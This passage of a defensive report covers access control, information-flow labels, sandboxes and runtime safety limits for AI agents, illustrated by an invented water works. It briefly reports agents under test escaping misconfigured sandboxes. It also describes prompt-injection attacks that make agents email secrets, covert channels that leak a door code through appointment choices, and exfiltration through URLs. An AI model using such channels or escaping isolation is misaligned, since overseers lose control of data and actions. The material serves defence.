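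The two methods can work together if the judge can only refuse calls. Fixed rules block the calls they forbid, and the judge checks the rest. A mistake or a planted instruction may cause the judge to block useful work or miss a bad call, but the judge cannot permit anything that the rules forbid.

### Attack success and completed work

Researchers most often test these systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent performs ordinary tasks in banking, travel, messaging and office work while attackers plant instructions in the material it reads. The researchers count how often the attacks succeed and how many of the user's tasks the agent completes.

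In Progent, a language model writes rules for each task from the user's request, and a deterministic procedure checks every call against those rules. The model may propose changes as the agent learns more. A solver, a program that settles logical questions, then determines whether the new rules would allow any call that the old ones did not. The system applies narrower rules at once, but wider ones need approval. Shi and colleagues report that 6% of changes needed approval. Their main results come from a setting that approved all of these automatically, as a careless user might.

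NOMOS takes its rules from the organisation's written policy and applies the same rules to every task. *SecureClaw* (2026) compares its own system with Progent and with CaMeL, which tracks where data came from. The table shows the results, but percentages are comparable only within each test.

| Test | System | Attacks that succeeded | Normal tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | No defence | 39.9% | 79.4% |
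| | Progent | 1.0% | 76.3% |
| AgentDojo banking, 26-billion-parameter open model | No defence | 46.5% | 79.2% |
| | Progent | 5.6% | 62.5% |
| | NOMOS | 0.0% | 70.8% |
| AgentDojo, SecureClaw's comparison | Progent | 3.8% | 60.8% |
| | SecureClaw | 0.6% | 60.8% |
| | CaMeL | 0.0% | 29.9% |

All of these systems stop most attacks, but they differ widely in how much work the agent can still finish. CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks and SecureClaw stopped all but 4, but CaMeL completed only about half as many normal tasks as SecureClaw. The banking test has only 16 normal tasks, so the difference between Progent and NOMOS on that test could be due to chance.

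Twelve of Progent's 16 failures in the banking test came from two requests to pay a bill, one of which was simply to pay it "like last month". Neither request specified the recipient's account, so rules derived from the request could not restrict it, and the attacker's account number was accepted. NOMOS allowed payments only to recipients the user had named or previously paid. That rule stopped the attacks however vague the request was, but it also blocked payment of a genuine bill whose account number appeared only in the bill.

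In Muruaga's tests, no attack succeeded against Progent when its rules were written by people instead of a language model. No attack succeeded against Muruaga's own system either. Progent checks calls the same way whoever wrote its rules, so its remaining weakness probably lies mostly in the rules. Writing them by hand is realistic for a water works, whose tasks vary little.

Muruaga also simulated an attacker with complete control of the model by inserting the attacker's call directly after the agent's first legitimate one. No attempt to send out data or money succeeded with the checkpoint, compared with 75% to 100% without defences, depending on the type of work. The success rate of destructive attacks fell from 38.6% to 4.0%, and that of attacks that altered records from 90.5% to 12.1%. Of the 18 attacks that still worked, 14 used the same type of action as the user's own task, such as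 creating a calendar event. The checkpoint also lowered the agent's task completion rate by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated person could approve high-impact actions, and by 13.9 points when nobody could.

Checking actions can help an agent complete more tasks. On τ²-bench, where customer-service agents have to follow a company's policy, 66.3% of an unguarded agent's changes to airline records broke the policy as Yu and colleagues encoded it. Under a more lenient reading of the policy's confirmation rule, 36.8% did. With NOMOS, the rate under the stricter reading fell to 2.6%, and the agent completed more tasks reliably. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) attributes a similar gain to blocking forbidden changes, which can leave a booking in a state from which the agent cannot recover.

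Wang and colleagues report that their rules intercepted over 90% of unsafe actions by coding agents, eliminated hazardous actions by simulated household robots, and kept self-driving cars within the law in every scenario tested. Rules written by OpenAI's o1 model did less well. For the robots, about 96% of the actions these rules flagged were hazardous, but the rules missed 29% of the hazardous actions.

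Most of these tests use attacks written in advance, which makes defences look stronger than they are. *AutoDojo* (2026) generates new attacks adapted to the defence. A detector model called PIGuard stopped every prewritten attack on one leading model, but 8.2% of the adapted ones succeeded. The detector also cut the share of normal tasks that the agent completed from 89.5% to 54.4%.

False refusals are harder to count, because a call refused during an ordinary task may have been the agent's mistake. Yu and colleagues estimate them by replaying recorded tasks that an unguarded agent had completed successfully and counting how many of its calls the rules would have blocked. One early rule would have refused 95.9% of the calls it governed. Among the final airline and shop rules, the highest refusal rate was 83.3%, for a tool with only six recorded calls. Before switching on a new rule, the water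 works could replay a year of its agent's calls, and the planner could check the refusals for work that should have gone ahead.

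## Separating networks and controlling information flows

A checkpoint that lets the maintenance agent read a pump's records has little control over what the agent does with them afterward. If the agent copies a door code from them into a message an hour later, the call that sends the message may look ordinary. Information-flow controls still apply to the data after the agent has read it. A deployer can apply them between networks, by limiting which connections exist, or inside the agent's software, by attaching labels to data.

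These controls protect secrecy, by limiting what information may leave a system, and integrity, by limiting what may influence it. *Lattice-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, 1993) gives the example of a payroll system, in which secrecy stops employees from finding out the boss's salary and integrity stops them from changing their own. At the water works, the equipment list mainly needs secrecy, while the chlorine dose mainly needs integrity because outsiders can do great harm by changing the dose but little by knowing it.

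### The Bell–LaPadula and Biba rules

Two models from the 1970s turn these aims into exact rules. The Bell–LaPadula model protects secrecy, and the Biba model protects integrity. Every principal p and every resource r has a label from an ordered scale. If λ is the secrecy label, the Bell–LaPadula rules are:

- p may read r only if λ(p) ≥ λ(r).
- p may write to r only if λ(p) ≤ λ(r).

If ω is the integrity label, the best-known version of Biba's model reverses both comparisons:

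- p may read r only if ω(p) ≤ ω(r).
- p may write to r only if ω(p) ≥ ω(r).

To protect secrecy, a program may read only data whose secrecy label is no higher than its own and write only to places whose label is at least as high. To protect integrity, it may read only data at least as trustworthy as itself and write only to places that are no more trustworthy.

The secrecy rule on writing is necessary because programs can copy what they read. Even if an access matrix stops a contractor from opening the equipment list, an authorised program can still copy the list into a file that the contractor can open. Sandhu describes a text editor that secretly makes such copies for the person who supplied it. The rules therefore assume that anything a program can read may end up in anything it writes. This assumption suits language models well, since nobody can reliably tell which parts of a model's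 input affected its output.

A request must satisfy both these rules and the access matrix. Suppose the works uses two secrecy labels, public and restricted, and two integrity labels, low for anything an outsider may have written and high for checked data. It labels the maintenance agent restricted and low, and the dosing model restricted and high. The table shows the most that the rules would then allow.

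| Resource | Secrecy | Integrity | Maintenance agent | Dosing model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractors' notes | public | low | read | nothing |
| Equipment records | restricted | high | read | read, write |
| Draft work orders | restricted | low | read, write | write |
| Dose setting | restricted | high | read | read, write |
| Email to contractors | public | low | read | nothing |

The agent needs a low integrity label because it reads contractors' notes, and that label prevents it from changing the dose. The dosing model cannot read the notes, so text planted in them cannot reach it directly. The access matrix restricts these permissions further. For example, it allows the dosing model only to recommend a dose.

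The Bell–LaPadula rule against writing to a lower classification level applies to programs but not to people, because a person with secret clearance is trusted to keep secrets out of a public document. An agent writes messages much as an employee does, but an attacker can influence it through the text it reads, so the works should apply the rule to the agent.

Secrecy rules alone let a public program write to a restricted file and possibly corrupt it. Integrity labels prevent this, but they must be separate from the secrecy labels. If one label served both purposes, the combined rules would let each program read and write only at its own level, which would block almost all information flow.

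Neither model deals with covert channels, which pass information through something not meant for communication. Sandhu describes a program that signals to another by using up memory, and notes that such channels are hard to find and close. An agent could use appointments in the same way. If it may offer a contractor any of 16 visiting times, each choice can convey 4 bits. A four-digit door code contains about 13.3 bits, so four appointments could reveal it. The works could close this channel by having ordinary software always offer the earliest free time.

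### Zones, buffer networks and one-way gateways

A network can enforce a rough version of these rules without labelling individual files. The ISA/IEC 62443 standards divide a plant into zones (groups of devices with similar security needs) and conduits (the controlled connections between them). *Zero Trust Security for Electric Operations Technology* (2023), from NERC, which oversees the reliability of the North American power grid, points out that zones can also separate devices on the same level of the Purdue model. The works could put the chlorine equipment in one zone and the main water pumps in another, so that an intruder who took over a water pump's controller could not send commands to the chlorine pump.

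A firewall on a conduit allows some traffic and blocks the rest. Some firewalls can interpret the protocols that industrial devices use, so the works could allow requests to read the chlorine level but block requests to change the dose. CISA describes finer control, with separate read and write permissions for individual data points inside a controller.

Plants often put a buffer network, also known as a demilitarised zone, between the OT and office networks. Computers on either side can exchange data with a server in the buffer network but cannot connect to each other. If the server holds a copy of the plant's past readings, office staff and AI components can use the copy without contacting any plant equipment.

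A one-way gateway, or data diode, is stricter than a firewall because its hardware can carry data in only one direction. A diode that only lets data out of an industrial plant protects the integrity of the plant's systems, since nothing can come back through it. It does not keep data secret, because it sends out whatever the plant's software gives it. An organisation that wanted to protect secrets would install the diode facing inwards, so that data can come in but not go out through it.

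Without replies, the sender cannot confirm that a message arrived, and a receiver that detects a gap cannot request the missing message. If the gateway loses 1 message in 1,000 at random, sending every message twice reduces the loss to about 1 in a million.

CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend pushing data out of operational technology (OT) so that the AI system needs no standing access to the plant. If a cloud service logs in to the plant's database to fetch readings, an intruder in that service can use the same login at any time. When the plant pushes the readings, its firewall can refuse every connection that starts outside. The firewall must still admit replies to connections the plant opened, and an intruder could put something harmful in one. A one-way gateway removes that risk too.

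### A dose calculated in the cloud

Suppose the works replaces its dosing model with a larger one that runs in the supplier's cloud. A recommendation could come about like this:

1. The chlorine analyser sends a reading to a database in the OT network.
2. Every 15 minutes, an export program selects four values (flow, temperature, cloudiness and chlorine level) and sends them out through a one-way gateway.
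3. A server in the buffer network checks that the values are plausible, logs the transfer and sends them to the supplier over an encrypted connection.
4. The cloud model calculates a dose of 2.1 mg/L and returns it to the buffer server.
5. A screen in the control room, connected to the buffer network but not to OT, displays the recommendation. The operator decides whether to enter it in the control system.

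Information no longer flows only one way once the operator types in the recommended number. Information from the cloud has then influenced the plant, even though no network connection carried it there. A recommendation must reach the plant to be useful, so the plant's management can only decide how much else could come in with it.

| Return path | What an intruder in the cloud could send | Main cost |
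|---|---|---|
| Operator types the dose | A bad dose, if the operator accepts it | Up to 96 entries a day, some with typing errors |
| Inward one-way gateway that accepts only a number | A bad dose | No person sees it unless the works adds a review |
| Ordinary two-way connection | Anything the protocol allows, including attacks on plant software | A permanent route into OT |
| Model runs inside OT | Nothing until the next model update | The works needs its own hardware and staff |

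A fixed format greatly limits what an intruder can send over the return path. If the importer accepts only doses from 0.00 to 10.00 mg/L in steps of 0.01, an intruder can choose among 1,001 values but cannot send a program, provided the importer has no exploitable fault. Many of those values would still be dangerous. If the importer also rejects doses outside the band from 1.8 to 2.2 mg/L, only 41 values remain.

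For advisory AI, CISA and ASD's ACSC suggest passing recommendations through the plant's existing change management. That works for a maintenance plan, but a new dose is due every 15 minutes, and a formal review of each one would take longer than that. The main safeguards for dosing therefore have to be the operator's check and the limits on the recommended dose.

Outbound data flows need limits to protect confidentiality. The agencies prefer that only the features or summaries the model requires be sent, which for the works means 384 numbers a day. Exporting 2,000 sensor readings every second would instead send about 173 million a day. The agencies warn that attackers can use centralised operational data to plan more precise attacks, and that a model trained on momentary readings may retain them. Suppliers abroad may also have to obey foreign governments.

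It may be better not to send the data at all. Zhou and Zhang compare a plan that processes records locally with one that sends them to a hosted service. The hosted plan may need all of its permissions even though the task can be done without them. A model that calculates a dose from four numbers could probably run on a modest computer at the works, so the supplier should have to show that its cloud version improves on this enough to justify the connection.

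The link to the cloud will sometimes fail. CISA recommends designing each zone to keep its critical functions running without outside networks, so the works must be able to dose without the cloud model. Data can also enter by routes that network diagrams don't show. For example, a technician can carry malware past a one-way gateway on a memory stick, so CISA wants owners to restrict removable media, verify signatures on its contents and audit its use.

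### Why zero trust needs adapting for OT

Network boundaries give little protection once an intruder is inside a zone. Zero trust addresses this by checking the user, the device and the circumstances of each request, and repeating the checks during a session. It fits the needs of AI components well, but CISA considers applying office IT methods wholesale to operational technology "neither reasonable nor feasible".

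NERC describes a control-room workstation that fails a check because it lacks recent security patches. The policy could move it to a quarantine network, where it can contact only the servers that fix such problems. An office worker whose computer was quarantined would lose an hour's work, but a control-room operator could be unable to monitor the pumps.

Office systems usually refuse requests they cannot verify. In OT, some subsystems must keep communicating even when verification fails, and NERC warns that blocking them could lead to deaths. Sensors and controllers at the lowest levels also tend to lack detailed access controls. Some links, such as those that coordinate the protection of power lines, need responses so fast that few security products can be used on them. Actively scanning a network for weaknesses is also risky because it can knock an old device offline.

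When equipment cannot perform the checks itself, the usual compromise is to put them in front of it. A gateway at the edge of a zone can verify requests for 20 old controllers, but it cannot stop one of them from attacking another. NERC advises starting in the buffer network and the control centre, where computers are newer and often have backups. Changes deeper in the plant may have to wait for a major upgrade or a planned outage, so the whole process can take years.

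Office and plant identities should also be separate. If the two networks share accounts, intruders who steal credentials from an office directory can use them to enter OT. CISA advises owners not to connect the two identity systems directly. At the works, the maintenance agent's office account should therefore not work on the OT network.

AI components can usually tolerate strict checks better than the equipment around them. If a water treatment works can dose chemicals without its AI model, a gateway can refuse any doubtful request from the model and the plant will keep running. This is no longer true if the plant comes to depend on the model.

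### Untrusted text, private data and outgoing messages

A contractor's service note can pass every network check and still contain an instruction for the maintenance agent, such as to email the equipment list to a stranger. The agent is vulnerable to data theft by prompt injection because it reads untrusted text, has access to private records and can send messages, which is much the same combination that elastic least privilege forbids. If the agent complied, text labelled low-integrity would determine where information labelled restricted goes.

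Training a model to ignore instructions it finds in the material it processes makes it more likely to ignore them, but doesn't guarantee it. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that agents often need to act on instructions they find. For example, an agent summarising a software problem may find that the problem depends on another and sensibly summarise both. Whether such a change of task is acceptable depends on where the new instruction came from and how far it extends.

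Web browsers have a similar problem with code that pages load from elsewhere. They track where each script came from and limit what it can reach. Agents generally lack reliable versions of these protections, because text from many sources mixes in the model's context. Christodorescu and colleagues analysed 11 real attacks on agents and found a failure of information-flow control in nearly all of them.

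Removing any one of the three elements would stop the theft, but each removal costs something.

| Element removed | Example at the works | What the works loses | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted text | The agent reads only staff records and contractors' tick-box answers | Contractors' descriptions of unusual faults | A member of staff pastes in an outsider's text |
| Private data | The agent reads notes but no equipment records | The ability to compare a fault with the pump's history | The agent sends false or embarrassing messages |
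| Outgoing messages | The agent drafts messages and the planner sends them | The planner's time | The planner sends a draft that contains a secret |

Removing an agent's email tool is not enough to stop it from sending out private information. An agent that can open any web address can put private text in the address, where the site's owner can read it. Shared documents and calendar invitations can also carry text out. The operator has to block or check all of these channels.

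Preventing theft does not prevent sabotage, which requires only that the agent reads untrusted text and has permission to change something. A planted note could make the agent draft an order for the wrong repair without sending anything outside. For most deployers, the best first step is probably still to stop the agent from sending messages outside on its own, since it can still read everything relevant and a person can check the few messages that go out. At four emails a day, checking them would take the planner little time.

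### Labels that follow the data

Labelled-data designs try to let an agent keep all three elements while controlling how they combine. CaMeL separates the part of the system that plans from the part that reads untrusted data. Suppose the planner asks the agent to have P-12's contractor visit, and to mention when the leak began. A planning model that has read only this request writes a short program:

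```
note = latest_note("P-12")
day  = extract_date(note)
firm = contractor_for("P-12")
send_email(firm, "Please inspect P-12. Leaking since " + day)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It passes the note to a separate reading model, which has no tools, to extract only a date. It records that the date came from an outsider's note and that the contractor's address came from the works' own records. Before sending the email, it checks these origins against a policy.

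If the note contains an instruction to email the equipment list to a stranger, the planning model never receives that instruction. The reading model does, but if the interpreter accepts only a date, the instruction can at most make that model return a wrong one. The program has no step that opens the equipment list. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that this design depends on tools with clear meanings, which clicks on a screen don't have.

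When a program combines two values, the result needs a label that reflects both. If c comes from a and b, and the labels form a simple scale, then

λ(c) = max(λ(a), λ(b)) and ω(c) = min(ω(a), ω(b)).

Combined information is as secret as its most secret source and only as trustworthy as its least trustworthy one. A message that combines a date from a contractor's note (public, low trust) with a detail from the equipment records (restricted, high trust) is therefore restricted and low trust. It should not leave the works without permission, and it should not influence the dose.

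Labels tend to drift towards the most restrictive combination. The low-water-mark policy, a variant of Biba, lowers a program's integrity label to that of the least trustworthy data it has read. If one record in ten contains an outsider's text and an agent reads 20 at random, it has about an 88% chance of ending up with a low label. CaMeL labels each value separately, so one such record doesn't lower the label of the whole session.

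CaMeL's strictness can prevent it from completing many useful tasks. In SecureClaw's AgentDojo comparison, CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only about half as many normal tasks as SecureClaw. Completion rates are likely to vary with the tools and policies. If the attacks were independent and typical, the result would put the true attack success rate below about 0.5% with 95% confidence. CaMeL's design is a better reason for confidence than this count, because the plan is finished before the system reads any planted text, so that text cannot rewrite it.

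Part of the loss is probably unavoidable. If the planner asks the agent to do whatever a contractor's note recommends, nobody can write the full plan before reading the note. An attacker who wrote the note would then choose the task, and the system could only limit the available choices.

Zhou and Zhang describe several later designs. Fides tracks secrecy and integrity labels as an agent reads and acts, and controls which data the model inspects. Trusted code around each tool assigns the labels, so if that code wrongly marked a contractor's note as high integrity, the note could influence protected actions. Multi-CaMeL extends the separation to several agents by sending trusted instructions and tool data through different channels. GAAP keeps a history of disclosures across tasks, which helps against an attacker who extracts a little information in each task.

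LLMbda, another of these designs, has machine-checked proofs of noninterference, which means that changing a protected input makes no difference to what an outsider can observe. For example, if a protected door code changed from 1234 to 9876 and the agent ran again, every outgoing message would have to stay the same. The proofs apply to a formal model of the system, so they do not cover channels the model omits. SafeFlow relies on a language model to judge some risks, so its rules can be no more reliable than those judgements.

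Labels can also restrict which clients' data an agent may combine. Sandhu describes the Chinese Wall policy for consultancies, under which a consultant who has seen one bank's confidential data may not see a competing bank's. A consultancy could apply this policy to an agent by giving it a separate session and memory for each client. The agent could then work for both banks, which the policy forbids a human consultant to do because a person would still remember the first bank's data while working for the second.

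### Who may relax a label

Strict labels would stop the maintenance agent from doing much of its job. It could not tell a contractor which pump was leaking, because that detail comes from restricted records, and no one could carry out its work orders while they remained low-integrity drafts. Somebody therefore has to be able to relax the labels. Declassification allows restricted information to go to a less restricted place, and endorsement allows less trusted information to influence a protected decision.

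The Bell–LaPadula rules do not specify who may change a file's label. A system could always obey both rules and still protect nothing if it relabelled every file as public just before somebody asked to read it. Some defenders of the model replied that it implicitly forbids label changes. McLean (1987) rejected this because the published model contained no such ban and one of its example rules changed labels. He also thought that a model without label changes would be too restrictive.

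Even making a file more secret can leak information. Sandhu notes that if a secret program reclassifies a public file as secret, the file disappears from public view, which can serve as a signal. The change is safe if a public program makes it, because that program has no secret information to leak.

A common solution is a sanitiser, a trusted program that removes sensitive details before information leaves. At the works, a sanitiser could release a pump's number and fault date but never a door code. Information from the restricted records could then reach a contractor only through the sanitiser. A fixed program that copies two fields is easy to check, but a language model that rewrites a whole record to remove secrets is much harder to trust, because a planted instruction could affect what it leaves in.

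Restricting the format of a source's answer does not prevent leaks either. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a system that asks a source whether a confidential draft may leave the company and accepts only yes or no. The answer contains almost no information, yet it determines whether the whole draft is released, so it should count only if the source has the authority to approve the release. In another of their examples, the user has already authorised Alice to receive a report. A trusted directory may supply her address, but a document that asks the agent to copy in Bob has no authority to add him.

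Nobody has a general answer to who should have the authority to release data. The user knows the purpose of the task but may not own the data, and the owner may not know why a contractor needs it. A language model can use information from both but may be following an attacker's instructions. People who have to approve every release may start approving requests without reading them.

For routine work, the best compromise is probably for the data's owner to write a short list of permitted releases in advance. The process engineer could allow the agent to send a pump's number, location and fault date to the contractor assigned to it. Anything else would need the engineer's approval. Such a list would cover repairs at a small plant fairly well, but it would be much harder to write for an office whose agent handles a different kind of document every day.

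### Sandboxes and limits on outgoing traffic

Labels protect data only while it stays within software that tracks the labels. If an agent can write and run its own programs, one might open a network connection without making a tool call, so neither the interpreter nor the checkpoint would receive the request. A sandbox limits a program to the files, processes and connections that the sandbox's owner has provided. Windows Vista applied a similar idea to Internet Explorer, running it at a low integrity level by default so that an attacker who took over the browser should not be able to change system files.

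Sandboxes can restrict agents at several points. Zhou and Zhang describe AgentBound, which confines the processes of MCP servers, and ceLLMate, which intercepts the requests that a browser sends to websites. An action's effect is usually clearer from these requests than from clicks. ceLLMate needs information from a website's developers to interpret the requests, so it works better on some sites than others.

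The sandbox should block all outgoing traffic by default and allow only named destinations. A list of allowed addresses may still be too broad. For example, if an operator lets its agent upload files to an online storage service, an attacker can open an account with the same service, which will have the same address. The operator therefore also has to check which account receives the upload.

A cap on the volume of outgoing data helps protect large collections. If a facility's equipment records occupy 200 megabytes and its AI agent may send 1 megabyte a day, copying them all out would take 200 days. The cap would not stop the agent from sending out a four-digit door code, so the facility should keep small, valuable secrets like this out of the agent's sandbox.

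Isolation can also fail without anyone noticing. In 2026, agents under test at several AI laboratories reached outside systems from environments that staff had misconfigured or wrongly believed were closed. A deployer should therefore test and monitor its isolation, even if the design looks sound. CISA gives similar advice about plant networks, where people bridge air gaps, misconfigure virtual networks and write overly permissive access rules.

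At the works, a harmless test program inside the sandbox could regularly try to contact a server that the works runs outside it. If the program succeeded, the isolation would have failed, though a failed attempt would show only that one route is closed. The data engineer should also run the test after every change to the network or the sandbox, and keep it away from old controllers that unexpected traffic could disrupt.

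The works also needs a monitor outside the sandbox, where the agent cannot alter its records. If the agent should contact only two addresses, the monitor can raise an alarm and cut the connection as soon as traffic goes to a third. If the works relied on a daily test alone, a mistake made just after a test could leave the sandbox open for almost 24 hours.

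## Independent safety limits on physical action

If the dosing pump at the invented water works sticks open, the chlorine level can keep rising even though every command to the pump was correct and authorised. Controls on networks and data cannot detect this, because they check messages and do not measure the water. An independent safety limit is a device or program, separate from the AI component, that keeps a physical process within safe bounds. It needs its own way to measure the process and its own way to change it.

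Kolhe (2026) argues in *AI Security* that authorisation itself becomes a safety system once agents control machines. Kolhe, who works for the identity-management company Okta, means permissions with fixed ranges, like the narrow band on the dosing model. These permissions limit only what the agent may request, so they don't protect against a fault such as a stuck pump.

### Range limits, rate limits and interlocks

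A range limit sets the lowest and highest values a quantity may take, and a rate limit sets how fast it may change. If the works lets the dose change by at most 0.05 mg/L every 15 minutes, a faulty model needs 10 hours to raise it from 2 to 4 mg/L, which gives staff time to notice. The same limit also delays corrections, so if the river water suddenly needs 3.5 mg/L, the dose takes 7.5 hours to rise from 2 mg/L to that level.

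An interlock prevents two conditions from occurring together. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a lift whose doors cannot open while it is moving. At the works, an interlock could stop the chlorine pump whenever the main water pump stops, since chlorine would otherwise collect in the still pipe. An electrical relay can do this without any software.

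A safety instrumented system combines a sensor, a simple controller and a device such as a valve. When a measurement crosses a threshold, the system puts the process into a safe state, meaning one that causes no harm if control stops. The controllers that the Triton intruders reprogrammed were part of such a system. At the works, such a system could close the outlet to the town if the treated water contained too much chlorine. The town would then use stored water for perhaps 12 hours.

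### The Simplex architecture

Shutting a process down is expensive, and an alternative is to keep it running under a simpler controller. Lui Sha described this arrangement, the Simplex architecture, in a 2001 paper. It has a complex controller that performs well but cannot be fully verified, a simple controller that engineers have verified, and a decision module that switches between them. Crenshaw (2008) describes the aim as keeping the simple controller's safety while gaining the complex controller's features.

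*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with two programs that sort a list, a slow one that is proven correct and a fast one that is not. The fast program may rearrange the items but cannot add, delete or alter any. A checker then reads the result once to see whether it is in order. If the order is wrong, or the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list. The output is always correct, even if a person does the sorting in place of the fast program.

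A physical process is harder to check, because the decision module often cannot determine whether a command is the right one. It instead checks whether the simple controller could recover from the state the command would produce, and rejects the command if not. Sha's real example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated flight controller and a second one based on the control laws of the older 747. The first should keep the aircraft within conditions the second can handle.

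Sha lists three properties that engineers must verify: faults in the complex component must not corrupt the simple one or the switching software, the simple controller must run on time, and it must work correctly despite the faults the designers assumed. The first property resembles the requirement that an AI component must not be able to alter its checkpoint. One of Sha's projects builds the simple controller directly into a programmable chip, where faults in an operating system cannot affect it.

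A second complex model from another supplier is a poor substitute for a simple fallback. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Foo's presentation of Sha's 2001 paper of the same title, argues that reliability depends less on how different the components are than on having one simple, reliable component for the critical functions. At the works, the fallback could be a controller that adds chlorine in proportion to the flow, at 2 mg/L, and uses no other input.

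Some processes have no fallback that engineers can verify in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace that verification. In one case study, neural networks prevent collisions within groups of F-16 aircraft, even though the networks sometimes produce unsafe commands. This approach gives engineers more fallbacks to choose from, but safety then depends entirely on the checks and on the model of the aircraft that the checks use.

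The designers also have to decide when the complex controller may take over again. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) reports that the traditional design never returns control to it. The paper proposes returning control and retraining the neural network after each unsafe command. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish a latched system, which keeps the fallback in control until a separate release condition is met, from an unlatched one, which returns control as soon as the process is back within its bounds. If the dosing model has a persistent fault, an unlatched system could switch back and forth every few minutes. It would be better for the works to keep the fallback in control until an operator has found the cause.

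The extra machinery is worthwhile only if the complex controller is much better than the simple one. Hobbs and colleagues advise designers to leave it out if a simple controller meets the requirements, because it adds cost, parts that can fail and openings for attackers. If dosing in proportion to flow is almost as good as using the model, the works does not need the model.

### When to switch as chlorine rises

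A process can still be within its limits when it is already too late to keep it there. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles an hour, which hasn't hit anything yet but can't brake in time. The decision module therefore has to act while the state is still recoverable, meaning that the fallback can keep the process within its limits from then on.

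*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common way to do this, which is to shrink the recoverable region by a margin based on the fastest possible change and the time between checks. At the works, the margin also has to cover the delays of the chlorine analyser and the dosing valve. Let m be the latest reading, e the largest measurement error and r the fastest rise the plant can produce. Let a be the analyser's delay, k the time between checks, v the time the valve takes to respond, and L the limit. The decision module should switch to the fallback when

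m + e + r(a + k + v) ≥ L.

Suppose the limit is 4.0 mg/L, the error is at most 0.1, and the level can rise by 0.2 mg/L a minute. The analyser takes 3 minutes, the module checks once a minute, and the valve needs 2 minutes. The module then has to switch when the reading reaches 4.0 − 0.1 − 0.2 × 6 = 2.7 mg/L. These figures are invented, and the following sequence shows the worst case, in which the level is 2.0 mg/L at 10:00 and starts to rise at full speed while the analyser reads 0.1 too low:

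1. At 10:04 the true level is 2.8.
2. At 10:07 the analyser shows 2.7 for the water of 10:04, but the module has just finished that minute's check.
3. At 10:08 the module checks again and hands control to the fallback. The true level is now 3.6.
4. At 10:10 the valve has reduced the dose, and the level stops rising at 4.0.

If the module had waited for a reading of 4.0, the chlorine level would have reached 5.2 before the valve responded. An analyser with a delay of 1 minute instead of 3 would raise the switching point from 2.7 to 3.1, giving the model a wider operating range without reducing safety. Too little chlorine is also dangerous, so the works needs a similar condition for a falling level.

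The calculation depends on r, the fastest rate at which the level can rise. If that rate is actually 0.3 mg/L a minute, the level can reach 4.6 mg/L with the same switching point. Engineers can estimate r by running the dosing pump at full power on a test loop, but they may overlook a combination of high dose and low flow that makes the level rise faster.

### Google's data-centre cooling in 2018

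*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes an early industrial system that used several of these limits together and controlled data centre cooling directly. Its predecessor, a model built in 2016 by Google and its AI company DeepMind, recommended cooling settings, but operators said that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision.

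Every five minutes, neural networks in the cloud received data from thousands of sensors and predicted how different cooling actions would affect energy use. The system discarded actions in which it had low confidence and checked the best remaining one against the operators' list of constraints. The data centre's own control system then checked the action again against its local constraints. If the AI violated a constraint, the cooling moved smoothly to a neutral state. Operators could also return cooling to conventional rules at any time.

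Google also confined the AI to a narrow operating range, which gave up some of the possible energy savings. Gamble and Gao report that savings still grew from 12% at launch to about 30% after nine months. They do not report how often the system fell back to its neutral state or whether the local check had its own sensors. The article is therefore better evidence that an AI can be useful within such limits than that the limits prevent accidents.

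### Tests on robots and aircraft

Recent experiments have measured how well such limits work when the physical system differs from the engineers' model of it. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) tested a Simplex design on a delivery robot that had to stay within 1 metre of its path. The decision module predicted the robot's position a short time ahead and switched to a simple steering controller if that controller could not recover from the predicted position.

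In an idealised simulation, looking ahead by one control step of 0.05 seconds was enough to keep the robot within the limit in all 4,000 runs, even though the researchers reversed the main controller's steering for three seconds in each. The physical robot, which skids and responds late, did much worse with the same setting. The table adds up the results for three sets of fallback controllers on three circular tracks.

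| Look-ahead | Times the fallback took over | Times the robot broke the limit | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 48 | 27 | 11.44 m |
| 0.25 s | 58 | 36 | 2.31 m |
| 0.50 s | 129 | 3 | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 s | 70 | 0 | 0.68 m |

The safety proof was correct for the mathematical model, but the model left out wheel slip and delays. Jäger and colleagues compensated by lengthening the look-ahead until the violations stopped. With no violations in 70 interventions, the true violation rate could still be about 4%. They then let a neural network drive the robot through an urban course with a look-ahead of 0.6 seconds. In three runs the robot never strayed more than 0.41 metres, and the fallback took over about once per run. Each decision took 0.03 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at most, within a control period of 50 milliseconds.

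Some limits blend two commands instead of switching between them. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested one on a modified F-16 fighter. If the pilot commands p and the fallback manoeuvre would command b, the aircraft receives roughly

(1 − λ)p + λb,

where λ rises from 0 to 1 as the aircraft approaches the edge of its recoverable region. In 14 test scenarios over five flights, the system kept the aircraft within limits on acceleration, altitude and location, even when the pilot deliberately tried to break them. The flights tested it only against a human pilot, but the filter does not depend on where a command comes from.

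A filter also depends on accurate measurements. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026) examined learned controllers that keep small drones apart when satellite positioning is unreliable. Giving the controllers a worst-case estimate of the drones' positions reduced near collisions by 90%. Using a filter to override the controllers' actions brought no measurable gain in safety. The filter used the same estimate but looked only one step ahead, which disrupted avoidance manoeuvres that the controllers had learned to carry out over several steps.

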